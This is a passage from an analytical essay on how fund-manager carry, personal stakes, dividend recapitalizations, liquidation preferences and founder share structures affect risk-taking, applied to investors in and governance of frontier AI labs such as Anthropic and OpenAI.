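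Phalippou's estimates can be used to check how often this happens. He collected performance data on 12,137 private capital funds raised between 2000 and 2019, including buyout, venture, property and private debt funds, and estimated each fund's carry from typical contract terms. For four large Apollo funds, his estimates totaled $9.36 billion, compared with the $9.44 billion the company reported.

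Total carry was more than $1 trillion, or 18% of investors' profits, slightly less than the average contractual rate of 19%. The 18% matches Phalippou's totals only if profit is measured before subtracting carry, as in the example above. Losses at failed funds would push this ratio above 19%, so they appear to have been small compared with the profits of successful funds.

But hurdle rates lower carry as a share of the funds' combined profit, which can cancel out the increase caused by funds that lose money. Suppose one fund gains $100 and pays $20 in carry, another gains $25 but misses its hurdle and pays nothing, and a third loses $20. Together they make $105 and pay 19% of it in carry, even though one lost money. Phalippou attributes the result partly to hurdles and partly to the funds' fairly even performance.

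Venture funds are a cleaner test because many have low hurdles or none. Phalippou reports that carry was 21% of profits at American venture funds and 20% at those elsewhere. His dollar totals suggest slightly higher shares. The American funds invested $302 billion, returned 1.67 times that amount to investors, and earned $61 billion in carry, which is about 23% of profit before carry. The same calculation gives about 22% for the other funds.

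At a contractual rate of 20%, a ratio of 21% would mean that losses at losing funds cancelled out about 5% of the profits of winning funds, and a ratio of 23% would mean about 13%. The true figures could be higher because some venture funds have hurdles. These losses therefore seem to matter more in venture capital than across private funds as a whole, but far less than in the example where the ratio was 40%.

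This fits with the extreme concentration that Jackson and Strebulaev found, because a fund pools many investments. A venture fund can lose everything on most of its companies and still make a profit on a few, and its manager receives carry only on the profit left after the losses. Failures inside a successful fund don't count as unshared losses in Phalippou's ratio, since they have already reduced the carry.

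The ratio also ignores management fees on funds that earn no carry, which made up 30% of the American venture funds. It compares carry with dollar profits, not with what investors could have earned elsewhere. In the smaller group of funds with full cash-flow records, the average venture fund returned about 4% less than the same money would have earned in the American stock market. A fund that trails the market can still pay its manager carry if it has no hurdle.

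Phalippou's figures use valuations up to the end of 2024, so they include some profits that funds had not yet turned into cash. When he assumed that unsold investments lost 10% or 25% of their value, total carry changed little, while a 90% loss removed about half of it. Venture funds were among the most sensitive because they held more unsold investments. Carry on an AI company is similarly uncertain until the fund sells its shares.

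### How pay changes in a boom

In a boom, managers' pay rises and more of it becomes fixed. Robinson and Sensoy compared contracts with the amount of money flowing into venture and buyout funds in the year each fund began. When more money was coming in, funds were larger and management fees were a higher percentage of the fund, so fees in dollars rose for both reasons. Carry percentages and managers' own stakes did not change with the cycle once they accounted for other fund features.

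Managers may have more bargaining power when investors are competing to get into their funds, and may use it to ask for pay that doesn't depend on performance. Because the contract lasts for the life of the fund, a manager who raises money at the height of a boom can keep collecting the agreed fees after prices have collapsed.

Robinson and Sensoy found no evidence that venture and buyout funds with higher fees had lower returns after fees, even among those raised in booms, so their managers apparently earned enough extra to cover the fees. But the data end in 2010 and come from one investor's holdings. The AI boom could be different, and it is hard to tell because the terms of most large funds are confidential.

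### Vehicles that hold a single AI company

More is known about special purpose vehicles, which pool money from several investors to buy shares in a single company. Mascarenhas reports in *How Investors Are Using SPVs to Buy Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* that demand for them has soared as investors look for ways to invest in the two companies. Some are small additions to an ordinary fund. When the venture firm Thrive Capital led a purchase of existing OpenAI shares, it also set up a vehicle of less than $10 million so that its limited partners could invest more in the company.

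Fees vary widely, even for investments in the same company. Delfineo (2026), a news summary, reports that Morgan Stanley charged clients a flat 1% to invest in Anthropic, while Goldman Sachs charged a 1.25% management fee and 17.5% of profits above an 8% return. An offer of Anthropic shares from MeetSelect in early 2026 had a one-time fee of 15% plus 15% of profits.

Some vehicles buy into other vehicles, and each layer can add its own charges. A market insider quoted in Fortune's *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (2026) described one such chain with total carry of more than 30%, a one-time fee of 20% and annual fees of 2%. Over five years, the fixed fees alone would total 30% of the investment. If they came out of the amount invested, the shares would have to rise roughly 40% for the investor to break even, before any carry. These are individual cases, one of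 them from an anonymous source, so they show how expensive a vehicle can be, not what most investors pay.

An organizer that charges a large one-time fee upfront keeps it even if the AI company later fails. In that case, the organizer loses only the money it invested itself. At 15%, the fee is almost as large, relative to the money raised, as the present value of all the fees that an average venture manager collects over the life of a fund.

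Single-company vehicles also bring back the deal-by-deal carry that many private equity funds abandoned decades ago. An investor who gains $100 on one AI lab and loses $50 on another through separate vehicles, each with 20% carry, pays $20 in carry. A single fund that held both labs would have charged $10.

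## What private equity evidence shows about pay and risk-taking

Fund managers' contracts give them a much larger share of profits than of losses, but that alone does not show that they take more risk. A direct test would compare managers who receive high and low rates of carry (their share of the profits), but almost every fund pays about 20%. Economists have instead compared managers who differ in how much of their own money is in the fund, how badly they need to raise another one, or how early they take cash out.

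### Managers with more of their own money at stake

A buyout manager's stake can be a small part of the fund but a large part of the manager's wealth. Bienz, Thorburn and Walz (2020), in *Ownership, wealth, and risk-taking*, studied 62 Norwegian companies that 20 buyout funds acquired between 2000 and 2010. Norway makes individuals' taxable wealth public, so they could compare managers' stakes with their wealth. The average stake was 3.7% of the fund, and the median was 1.5%. For the partners in the management firms, these stakes averaged 93% of taxable wealth, with a median of 48%. The true shares of wealth were lower, because Norwegian tax records value homes far below their market price.

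Their model shows why wealth should matter. A manager chooses how risky a company to buy, measured by q, the probability that it ends in an extreme result, good or bad, instead of a middling one. The manager chooses

q = [(G − L) + (α/β) × M] / 2c,

where G is the extra value in the good case, L is the shortfall in the bad case, α is the rate of carry, β is the manager's stake, M reflects how much more carry a riskier company can be expected to bring, and c is the manager's dislike of risk. With 20% carry, α/β is 20 for a manager who owns 1% of the fund and 5 for one who owns 4%, so a larger stake weakens the pull of the carry. Bienz and colleagues assume that c falls as people get richer, which means that a wealthy manager takes more risk at any given stake. In the model, riskier companies are also worth more on average, so a manager's caution costs the fund's investors money.

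The researchers measured risk mainly by asset beta, which is how strongly the value of a company's business moves with the stock market, leaving aside the effect of its debt. Asset beta averaged 0.47, but it was 0.41 when managers' stakes relative to their wealth were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. Debt was then 71% of the company's assets, compared with an average of 62%. Managers with more to lose also put a smaller part of the fund into each company. An earlier draft, *Skin in the game, wealth and risk-taking* (2017), gave larger effects, with asset beta falling to 0.39 and debt rising to 77%. It calculated them using the standard deviation across the 20 funds, which was 1.73, compared with 1.33 across the 62 companies.

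A steadier business can take on more debt, but the debt makes its shares riskier. Bienz and colleagues conclude that the steadier business lowers that risk more than the debt raises it, because equity beta, which includes the effect of debt, falls from 0.69 to 0.50. The published version, *Fund ownership, wealth, and risk-taking* (2023), also concludes that overall portfolio risk falls.

This is the least secure of their results. They assume that lenders bear no market risk, in which case the usual formula divides asset beta by the share of the company not financed by debt. At the average values this gives 0.47/0.38, or about 1.24. For managers with more at stake, it rises to 0.41/0.29, or about 1.41. An average across individual companies need not match a calculation from averages, but 1.24 is far from the reported 0.69.

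The study has other weaknesses. None of the 62 companies had listed shares, so Bienz and colleagues estimated each one's asset beta from five similar companies on the Oslo stock exchange. Their measure therefore reflects the kind of company a manager bought, but not how much risk the manager took in running it. They had returns for only 26 of the companies, too few to tell whether the more cautious managers served their investors better or worse.

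The results also depend on how one measures the stake. The percentage of the fund that managers owned and the dollar amount of their stake both predicted lower volatility (smaller day-to-day swings in the share prices of the comparable listed companies), but neither predicted asset beta or debt. The stake relative to wealth predicted asset beta and debt but not volatility. The model does not explain why each measure predicts one kind of risk and not the other, and with only 11 management firms in the sample, chance could be part of the reason.

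Managers agree on their stakes when they raise a fund, before they choose its companies, so the companies cannot have determined the stakes. A manager's natural caution could still explain the pattern by affecting both the stake and the choice of companies. Bienz and colleagues reply that cautious managers would prefer small stakes as well as safe companies, but they found that smaller stakes went with riskier companies.

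The evidence from venture capital is different. *Skin in the game* (Jia and Wang, 2017) found that as managers of Chinese venture funds held larger stakes in them, they at first invested faster, farther from home and in a narrower range of industries. According to a CFA Institute summary (2018), the pattern reversed at a stake of about 14%, above which managers stayed closer to home, spent longer checking companies and diversified more. Most venture managers own 1% or 2% of their funds. If the Chinese pattern holds elsewhere, doubling or tripling such a stake would lead them to invest faster and specialize more, and only a much larger stake would make them more careful.

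Larger stakes may also go with better results. *Do GP Commitments Matter?* (2024) examined 1,503 private equity funds raised between 1994 and 2019 and found that performance rose with the manager's stake up to about 10% of the fund. In their smaller sample, Robinson and Sensoy had found no relation between managers' stakes and returns after fees. Better performance is not evidence of lower risk. The larger stakes may also not have caused it, because managers who expect a fund to do well have good reason to put more of their own money into it.

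### The need to raise another fund

A manager who loses investors' money may never raise another fund. In the earlier example, a manager with no stake in the fund expected 4 from the cautious plan, which always made a profit, and 12 from the bold plan, which made one 30% of the time. Suppose the manager's next fund is worth F to them, and investors will back it only if the current one makes a profit. The cautious plan is then worth 4 + F and the bold plan 12 + 0.3F, so the manager prefers the cautious plan if F is more than about 11.4.

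Which plan the manager prefers depends on what investors take as proof of skill. If they back only managers who at least double their money, the cautious plan no longer leads to another fund, and the manager clearly prefers the bold plan. If the manager has already raised the next fund, F is the same either way, so the manager again compares only 4 with 12.

Chung, Sensoy, Stern and Weisbach estimated in 2012 how much performance affects managers' pay through later fundraising. Crain (2013) reports in *Venture Capital and Career Concerns* that, for a first venture fund, they found this effect to be about as large as the carry's. In the example, an F of 12 would match the bold plan's average carry, and the cautious plan would win by 16 to 15.6. The prospect of a next fund can therefore slightly outweigh the carry's incentive to choose the bold plan.

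Crain tested this idea using data from the investment firm Neuberger Berman on the cash flows of every company in 181 venture funds. He found that managers who did well early in a fund raised the next one sooner and then took more risk with the money they had left. Three years into a manager's first fund, a 10% higher reported annual return was associated with 14% higher variance, a measure of spread, in the results of later investments. It was also associated with 5% larger initial investments, which left the fund less diversified. These effects were strongest among inexperienced managers.

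The rewards for performance also encouraged caution, because poor performance often meant no next fund, while outstanding performance brought only a somewhat larger fund than good performance did. Managers whose profits came from one or two huge winners found it harder to raise another fund than managers with many moderate successes, perhaps because investors could not tell whether the winners reflected skill or luck. The published version, *Venture capital and career concerns* (Crain 2018), also concludes that the market for follow-on money discourages risk-taking.

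The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Early success may bring a manager offers from more ambitious startups, and that alone could make the later investments riskier. An investment in a private company produces only one final return, so Crain had to infer risk from how widely returns scattered around the values his model predicted. He also doesn't rule out that a few managers who are far behind gamble to catch up. Studies of mutual funds and hedge funds have found that poor performers take more risk, and Ljungqvist, Richardson and Wolfenzon predicted the same for buyout funds in 2007.

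The successful managers in Crain's sample took more risk, even though carry on the whole fund should have made them careful to protect their earlier profits. Crain also argues that the cautious investments were often the worse ones, and that carry partly corrects managers' reluctance to take risks that would benefit their investors. If he is right, option-like pay can raise risk to the level investors want without exceeding it.

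The prospect of another fund may restrain skilled managers more than others. Buchner and Wagner (2017), in *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?*, modelled the pay of private equity managers and found that the current fund's fees alone reward excessive risk. Once they included pay from later funds, skilled managers did better by reducing risk. The study calculated incentives and did not observe managers' behaviour. Part of the model is consistent with *Size, Returns, and Value* by Braun, Dorau and colleagues (2026), which found that private equity firms entrust skilled managers with more capital and that these managers have better careers, so they have more future income to protect.

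Concern for reputation can make venture investors more cautious than is good for their clients. *Venture Capital and Capital Allocation* (Piacentino, 2017), a theoretical draft, models an investor who cannot tell good startups from bad but wants to look skilled. Everyone eventually finds out if the investor backs a bad company, but nobody learns of the mistake if the investor turns down a good one, because it never gets funded. The investor therefore rejects companies that would probably have made money. This hurts clients but can benefit the public, because fewer bad companies reach the stock market and buyers there can have more trust in the ones that do.

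### Taking cash out before the outcome is known

In a dividend recapitalization, the owners of a company have it borrow money and pay the proceeds to them. Bhardwaj, Gupta and Howell (2025), in *Capital Structure & Firm Outcomes*, studied 61,628 American buyouts, 1,572 of which led to such a payout. They give typical figures of $501 million for the company's value, $256 million for its existing debt and $214 million for the new loan. The payout turns the owners' $245 million in shares into $214 million in cash and $31 million in shares. If the company then loses $200 million in value, the owners lose only $31 million and the lenders bear the other $169 million. Without the payout, the owners would have lost all $200 million.

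Among companies that took on debt to make these payouts, 9.2% went bankrupt or had to restructure their debts within ten years, compared with 3.4% of similar companies that did not. But owners tend to choose their largest and healthiest companies for these payouts, so the simple comparison probably understates how much the debt harms them.

To isolate the effect of the debt, Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for something that made payouts more likely but was unrelated to the company's condition. Most of these loans end up in investment vehicles that each hold loans to at least 100 companies. A bank helps set up each vehicle and approves the loans that go into it. When a private equity firm's usual banks are setting up many vehicles, the firm can borrow more cheaply and is more likely to arrange a payout. The average payout loan makes up only about 1% of a vehicle, so banks do not set up vehicles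 for the sake of any one company.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then compared companies in the same line of business that private equity firms of similar size had bought at about the same time. Some of the private equity firms had better access to cheap loans than others. If the companies owned by those with better access later got into trouble more often, the payouts were the likely cause. This inference holds only if the banks' activity affects a company solely by making a payout more likely. The researchers give good reasons to believe this, but nobody can test it directly.

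| Who is affected | What happens after the payout | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The chance of bankruptcy or debt restructuring within ten years rises by 22 percentage points | Causal estimate |
| Workers at companies that survive | Wage growth over four years falls by 53 percentage points | Causal estimate |
| Existing lenders | The market price of their loans falls in the surrounding months | Correlation |
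| The fund, on this company | The annual rate of return rises, largely because cash arrives sooner | Causal estimate |
| The fund's investors, on the whole fund | The total cash they get back falls relative to what they paid in | Causal estimate |
| The fund's manager | Raising a new fund within a year becomes more likely | Causal estimate |

The 22-point increase is 2.4 times the 9.2% average among companies that made payouts. It applies to companies whose owners borrow only because credit is cheap, which are probably weaker than the usual candidates. Some of the other estimates are too large to take literally. The fall in total cash returned equals 97% of the average, which would leave a fund's investors with almost nothing, and the estimated increase in how long owners keep a company is almost 13 years, against an average of about six. The direction of these effects is more credible than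 their size.

Good outcomes also became more common. Companies that made payouts were more likely to list on the stock market, and there was some evidence that the survivors among them were more likely to grow revenue very rapidly. The payouts therefore widened the range of results, as the theory of option-like claims predicts for owners with little left to lose. Workers and existing lenders gain much less from the best results, so a wider range is worse for them.

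The effect on the fund is harder to explain, since a payout that raises the return on one company should not lower the return on the fund. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that an early payout makes the fund look successful and helps the manager raise the next one, which then draws the manager's attention away from the old one. Consistent with this, funds that took payouts made fewer new buyouts afterwards and earned less on them. Managers who care about their reputation benefit from whatever investors can see when deciding whether to invest. The wish to raise another fund apparently made the venture managers Crain studied cautious, but it gave these buyout managers a reason to load companies with debt.

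### Patients and workers

Patients often have much less power to protect themselves than workers and lenders, who have contracts with the company. Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta studied deaths among people who went to American nursing homes for short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Private equity owners attracted healthier patients, so comparing death rates directly would have made their homes look safer than they were. Because people tend to choose a home nearby, the researchers compared patients who lived closer to a private equity home with patients who lived closer to another kind. They estimated that private equity ownership raised the risk of death by about a tenth for patients whose choice depended on distance. They also found that nurse staffing fell.

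Private equity ownership does not always harm the people it affects. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after buyouts of publicly traded American companies.

The difference may lie in who bears the losses. American employers usually pay for workplace injuries through insurance, which costs more after many claims, so an owner who prevents injuries saves money. A nursing home that cuts staff also saves money, and patients may not be able to judge its care until they live there. This explanation fits the argument's third premise, that losses matter most when the people who bear them cannot price or refuse them, but neither study was designed to test it. Both studies also compare kinds of owner, and a buyout changes a company's debt, management and managers' pay at the same time. The studies therefore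 cannot show that carried interest caused the deaths or prevented the injuries.

### What carries over to AI

Buyout managers can replace a company's chief executive, cut its staff and decide how much it borrows. Venture investors in a frontier lab own a minority stake, and the lab's leaders decide what to train and when to release it. A venture manager's pay can therefore affect the amount and terms of a lab's funding much more directly than it affects how carefully the lab tests a model. The venture studies by Crain and by Jia and Wang are thus the closest comparisons, although they cover ordinary startups.

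Crain's results suggest that venture managers are least restrained from taking risks after early success. The firms that in November 2026 stood to make ten or more times their investment in Anthropic should have little trouble raising another fund. They also have large unsold gains to lose, but having gains to lose did not stop successful managers in Crain's sample from taking more risk. However, those managers were mostly choosing among small companies, and probably few had a single holding that dominated their fund the way a stake in Anthropic can.

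Reputation may also work differently when the company is famous. In Piacentino's model, investors can reject a good startup without hurting their reputation because no one learns what it would have been worth. Piacentino finds that this bias toward caution weakens when the market can learn the value of rejected companies. Anyone can see from Anthropic's share price that a venture firm that turned it down made a mistake. With frontier labs, the bias could plausibly reverse, since a manager who loses money on AI alongside everyone else may look less foolish than one who missed it.

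The evidence on debt is harder to apply to AI labs. A dividend recapitalization leaves a company with new debt payments and gives it nothing in return. A lab that commits to years of payments for computing also has to pay in bad years, but it gets computing power in return. Investors in a lab can take cash out early through a secondary sale, in which they sell existing shares to someone else. This reduces what the seller can still lose, as a recapitalization does, but it adds no debt to the lab, and the buyer takes over the seller's risk. The large rise in distress that Bhardwaj and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about the effects of secondary sales.

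None of these studies measures catastrophic harm. Asset beta measures how a company's value moves with the stock market. A lab's beta could be low even if its models were dangerous to the public, or high because AI shares dominate the market. Rare disasters are also nearly impossible to study this way. If one company in 10,000 caused a catastrophe, a sample of 62 would almost certainly contain none, and the 61,628 buyouts would contain about six. Gupta and his co-authors could detect harm in nursing homes because deaths there are common.

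### Larger stakes and later pay as remedies

Managers who share too little in losses could be required to invest more of their own money, but the Norwegian results suggest that a rule based on a percentage of the fund would work unevenly. Suppose two managers each put $10 million into a $1 billion fund, a stake of 1%. If one has $20 million and the other has $1 billion, the first is risking half their wealth and the second is risking 1%. The richer manager would have to invest $500 million, or half the fund, to risk the same share. A percentage rule is therefore weakest for people who have already made a fortune, including those who made it from AI.

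Investors could set the stake according to the manager's wealth, but most countries do not publish the tax records that made the Norwegian study possible. Another way to raise managers' exposure is to lend them money to invest in the fund. Bienz and colleagues cite a press report that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, asked executives to take on personal loans, some more than ten times their base salary, to invest in its $97 billion Vision Fund. Borrowing makes managers more careful only if they expect to repay the loan even if the fund fails.

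A larger stake can also have unwanted effects. In the Norwegian sample it was associated with more debt, which leaves lenders and workers more exposed if the business does badly. Among the Chinese venture funds it was associated with bolder investing, up to a level that few managers elsewhere come near. *Skin or Skim?*, a study of hedge funds, finds that managers put their own money into whichever of their strategies are hardest to expand, then restrict outsiders' access to them. Their stakes are associated with better performance, but outside investors get less of the benefit.

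Deferred pay has an advantage here because it grows with success. After the 2008 financial crisis, European rules required banks and other financial institutions to spread bonuses over several years and allowed them to reclaim some of the money. Bienz and colleagues compare this with building up an ownership stake. Suppose a manager has $20 million in other wealth and has earned $144 million in carry that the fund has not yet paid. Almost 88% of the manager's wealth still depends on the fund. If the fund instead pays the carry immediately and cannot reclaim it, the manager is rich and has little at stake. The Norwegian managers in that position bought riskier companies.

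The timing of the payment matters because managers have some control over when bad news comes out. Chakraborty and Ewens (2018), cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues, found that venture managers delay revealing poor results until they have raised their next fund. Deferred carry that depends on a manager's own valuations could therefore reach the manager before the losses appear. Paying it only after the fund has sold its shares would be safer. Deferral stops working once the fund has lost so much that the unpaid carry is worthless.

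Both remedies make managers share in their investors' losses but not in harm to outsiders. In the earlier example of a $100 million project with a small chance of doing $15 billion of damage, a manager who supplied all the money would expect to gain $100 million and so would still go ahead. A contract could cancel a manager's deferred carry if a company in the fund caused serious harm, even if the investment made money. But the limited partners who negotiate these contracts do not pay for that harm either, so they have little reason to ask for such a clause.

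## What AI founders and employees stand to lose

A venture fund can survive the failure of one company because it owns many, but a founder usually has most of their wealth and years of work invested in a single company. By the same reasoning that applied to fund managers with large personal stakes, founders should be more cautious than their investors.

### A fortune in one company

*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) compares what founders of venture-backed companies received over about 20 years with what they could have earned in a safe salaried job. Founders typically accept a below-market salary and make their money only when the company goes public or another company buys it. The average payout was $5.8 million, but about three-quarters of founders received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars.

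If three-quarters receive nothing, the rest average about $23 million. Suppose each of them receives exactly that. For someone with $700,000 in savings and a γ of 2 (fairly cautious, in the earlier formula), a one-in-four chance of $23 million is worth the same as a certain $220,000. For someone equally cautious with $10 million in savings, it is worth the same as a certain $2.1 million.

In an earlier version of the study, which put the average payout at $4.4 million, Hall and Woodward calculated that a person with a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 2 and less than $700,000 would be better off keeping a salaried job. They concluded that startups attract people who mind risk less, have more money, prefer running a company to being an employee, or are optimistic about their products. Founders may therefore be less cautious than their exposure suggests, and an optimistic founder can make a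 bad bet even when nobody else shares the loss.

### How investors win founders' consent to risk

In *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors want companies to take more risk than their founders would choose, and reward founders for agreeing. They cite one large investor's records, in which about 6% of venture investments produced about 60% of the returns. A company that grows steadily and sells for a modest profit does little for a fund that depends on such rare successes, but the same sale could make the company's founder rich for life.

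In their model, a founder with no other wealth needs $20 million and raises it in two equal rounds. After the first round, the founder chooses a cautious plan or a bold one, and no contract can settle this choice in advance. Each plan has four equally likely outcomes. Under the cautious plan, the company is worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, for an average of $33 million. Under the bold plan, it is worth $50 million in one case, $150 million in another and nothing in the other two, for an average of $50 million.

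The bold plan is therefore better for the founder and investors combined. But the founder may still avoid it, because it has a 50% chance of leaving the founder with nothing. Broughman and Wansley measure the founder's satisfaction by the square root of the money received, so $100 million is only ten times as good as $1 million. If the investors hold common shares like the founder's, the founder slightly prefers the cautious plan.

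Venture investors normally buy preferred shares instead, whose right to be repaid first is called a liquidation preference. In the model the investors take the first $20 million and also a percentage of the rest, so the founder receives a fraction of

max(0, V − 20),

where V is the company's value in millions of dollars. This is the payoff of a call option, with the investors' $20 million as the fixed price.

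The table, calculated from Broughman and Wansley's figures, shows the founder's average payout and the guaranteed payment the founder would find equally good. It leaves out the percentage the first-round investor takes, which does not affect which plan the founder prefers.

| Shares the investors hold | Founder's plan | Average payout | Equally good certain payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Cautious | $23 million | $18.9 million |
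| Common | Bold | $40 million | $17.8 million |
| Preferred | Cautious | $15 million | $5.8 million |
| Preferred | Bold | $35 million | $14.9 million |

The liquidation preference makes the cautious plan much worse for the founder, who now receives nothing if the company sells for $20 million or less, without making the bold plan more attractive. It also leaves the founder with more risk, so investors have to offer something in return to get the founder to sign.

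Investors can offer founders early cash. Suppose the company does well after the first round and the investor buys $2 million of the founder's shares at a fair price. The founder's average payout, after subtracting the first-round investor's stake, stays at $30 million. But the guaranteed payment that the founder would value equally rises from about $12.7 million to $15.2 million, because the founder no longer risks ending up with nothing after a promising start. The investor gives up nothing on average. The gain is this large partly because the founder in the model has no savings. With $5 million elsewhere, the founder would gain only about $0.8 million from the same sale.

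Investors can also offer founders job security. In the model, an investor who replaces the founder when the company struggles raises the company's average value from $50 million to $51.25 million. But a replaced founder loses the satisfaction of running the company, which Broughman and Wansley value at $2 million, so the founder very slightly prefers an investor who promises not to interfere.

If the company fails, investors can soften the loss by arranging for another company to hire the founders and some of the staff, finding the founders new jobs, or backing their next startup. They also rarely sue founders or criticize them in public. Contracts cannot easily guarantee any of these favors, so founders have to rely on an investor's reputation for granting them.

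### Investors as monitors, and objections to the new view

An older theory, developed by William Sahlman in 1990, says the same contracts protect investors from founders who know more than they do and might waste the investors' money. Investors pay in stages, sit on the board and replace founders who perform badly. Sahlman and later scholars recognized that founders' shares resembled options and worried that founders would gamble, but they expected watchful investors to stop them. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors often encourage founders to gamble.

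Investors seem to have loosened their control over startups. Broughman and Wansley report that investors controlled 37% of startup boards after the first major funding round in 2002, but 10% in 2017. In a study from the 1990s, 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% of founding chief executives lost the job within four years.

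The mobile security company Good Technology shows how investors can favor a gamble. In March 2015 its board dismissed an offer of $825 million, expecting a stock market listing to value the company at $1 billion or more. After a poor quarter the board postponed the listing, and in September it sold the company for $425 million. Common shareholders received $40 million because investors with preferred shares were paid first. When the common shareholders sued, the judge found evidence that the directors' own interests had made them more willing to take risks than loyal directors would have been. The case settled for $52 million before trial.

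Investors may have loosened their control simply because they had too much money to invest in too few promising startups, so founders could demand better terms. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition among investors matters but doubt that it is the full explanation, since investors could have competed by paying more for their shares.

The type of preferred shares investors hold also affects how much risk founders want to take. In a sample of 213 investments that Broughman and Wansley cite, about 80% of contracts used convertible shares. Holders of these shares must choose between the liquidation preference and an ordinary share of the proceeds, whereas the investors in the model receive both. If a company's value is near the point where investors would convert, its founder can lose more from a fall than they would gain from an equal rise, which encourages caution.

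Investors could also avoid the problem by choosing founders who already like risk, and Hall and Woodward's conclusion suggests that many founders do. Broughman and Wansley reply that this would exclude many good companies, and that most startups have several founders, some of whom are likely to be cautious.

Broughman and Wansley's evidence about behavior is mostly indirect. Outsiders cannot hear what investors tell founders in private or see which safer plans a founder rejected, so they rely on public advice and prominent cases such as Uber and WeWork. Their theory also partly conflicts with Crain's finding that many moderate successes help a manager raise another fund more than one or two huge winners do. That gives investors some reason to value the modest results that, in Broughman and Wansley's view, they disdain.

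### Early cash at frontier labs

A founder who sells some shares early may become bolder even if investors ask for nothing in return. *Entrepreneurial Finance and Nondiversifiable Risk* finds that an owner's risk aversion can cancel the temptation to gamble at lenders' expense. The earlier example of a company that owed 100 shows how this restraint can disappear. Its safe project left the owners with 10 or 30, and its risky one with 0 or 80. An owner who has 1 elsewhere and values every doubling of wealth equally would choose the safe project.

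This owner would instead prefer the risky project after selling half of the shares for 10, a fair price if the company follows the safe project. The owner would then have 11 in cash and receive 5 or 15 more from the safe project, or 0 or 40 more from the risky one. Failure would no longer mean ruin, and the remaining shares would still offer a large gain.

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic's existing shareholders sold $1.9 billion of stock in its offering, but this was only around 0.1% of the company, so as a group they still had almost all of their holdings at risk.

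At these valuations, selling even a tiny part of a stake can remove the fear of poverty. Suppose a founder owns 1% of a lab worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading. Selling one-hundredth of that $17.5 billion stake would bring $175 million before tax. If the lab then became worthless, the founder would have lost 99% of their wealth and would still be very rich. Standard models assume that a 99% loss is equally painful at any level of wealth, and so predict that this founder would be cautious. But if a person has little use for money beyond the first $175 million, the risk of losing the rest may not restrain them much.

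The liquidation preference matters far less at a leading lab than in Broughman and Wansley's example. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even if all of it had carried a preference, the company would have had to lose about 92% of its first-day value before the preference cost the founders anything, and a listing usually ends the preference anyway. The founders' shares in such a lab rise and fall almost equally with its value, so their exposure to gains and losses is much more balanced than that of a fund manager who receives 20% of the profits. Founders of a lab that has raised a lot of money but is now worth little have a stronger reason to gamble.

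### Soft landings and the position of employees

Founders of weaker AI companies have moved into good jobs at larger ones. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the company's staff, and paid to license its models. Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. Later that year, Google hired back the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed its technology.

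These deals support Broughman and Wansley's point that a struggling company need not ruin its founders. But the founders were probably protected mainly because large technology companies valued their skills, whether or not venture investors had promised them anything. This protection works best when one lab fails and its rivals are still hiring. If the whole industry ran short of money, fewer companies could afford to rescue anyone.

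Ordinary employees also have a lot at stake. OpenAI paid its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based compensation (Fore, 2026). Someone who receives that much stock each year can soon have most of their wealth in OpenAI. Broughman and Wansley argue that employees at venture-backed companies share the risk of bold plans they didn't choose, and don't receive the favors that investors give founders.

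One example is Trados, a translation software company that sold for $60 million. Its board had adopted a bonus plan that gave three executives $7.8 million of the price. The investors took the other $52.2 million through their liquidation preferences, so common shareholders received nothing. A former employee who owned about 5% of the stock sued. The judge found that the investors on the board had conflicts of interest, but he upheld the sale because the company had no realistic chance of growing enough to make the common shares valuable.

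Frontier lab employees have more power than this because they are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The employees had a financial reason to want stability, since OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy some of their shares. It is unclear how much the money mattered, because they may also have trusted Altman or objected to how the board acted. Still, the episode shows that employees with large stakes and good alternatives can overturn a decision by people who have no shares.

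### Who can restrain the founders

Anthropic's founders have stronger protection than an investor's informal promise would give them. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement describes a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company initially owned by the seven co-founders holds this share.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, which it holds through its own class of shares. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Employees other than the founders receive another class of shares, which lets them vote only on limited matters. None of these special shares gives its holder any claim on Anthropic's money.

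Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust takes over if enough founders leave. The founders' control makes it hard for outside shareholders to push them toward a bold plan or to stop them from choosing one. Because the Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes, the founders could greatly reduce what they stand to lose by selling ordinary shares, without reducing their voting power.

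The trustees gain nothing when the share price rises, so they have no option-like pay to encourage risk-taking. They also lose no money if the company fails, so any caution has to come from their judgment and sense of duty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so it is uncertain how strongly the trustees would resist a profitable but dangerous decision.

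The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. Its directors do not own its shares, but a fall in OpenAI's value would reduce what they could give away. They therefore have a charitable reason both to protect the company's value and to increase it.

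### A chief executive without shares

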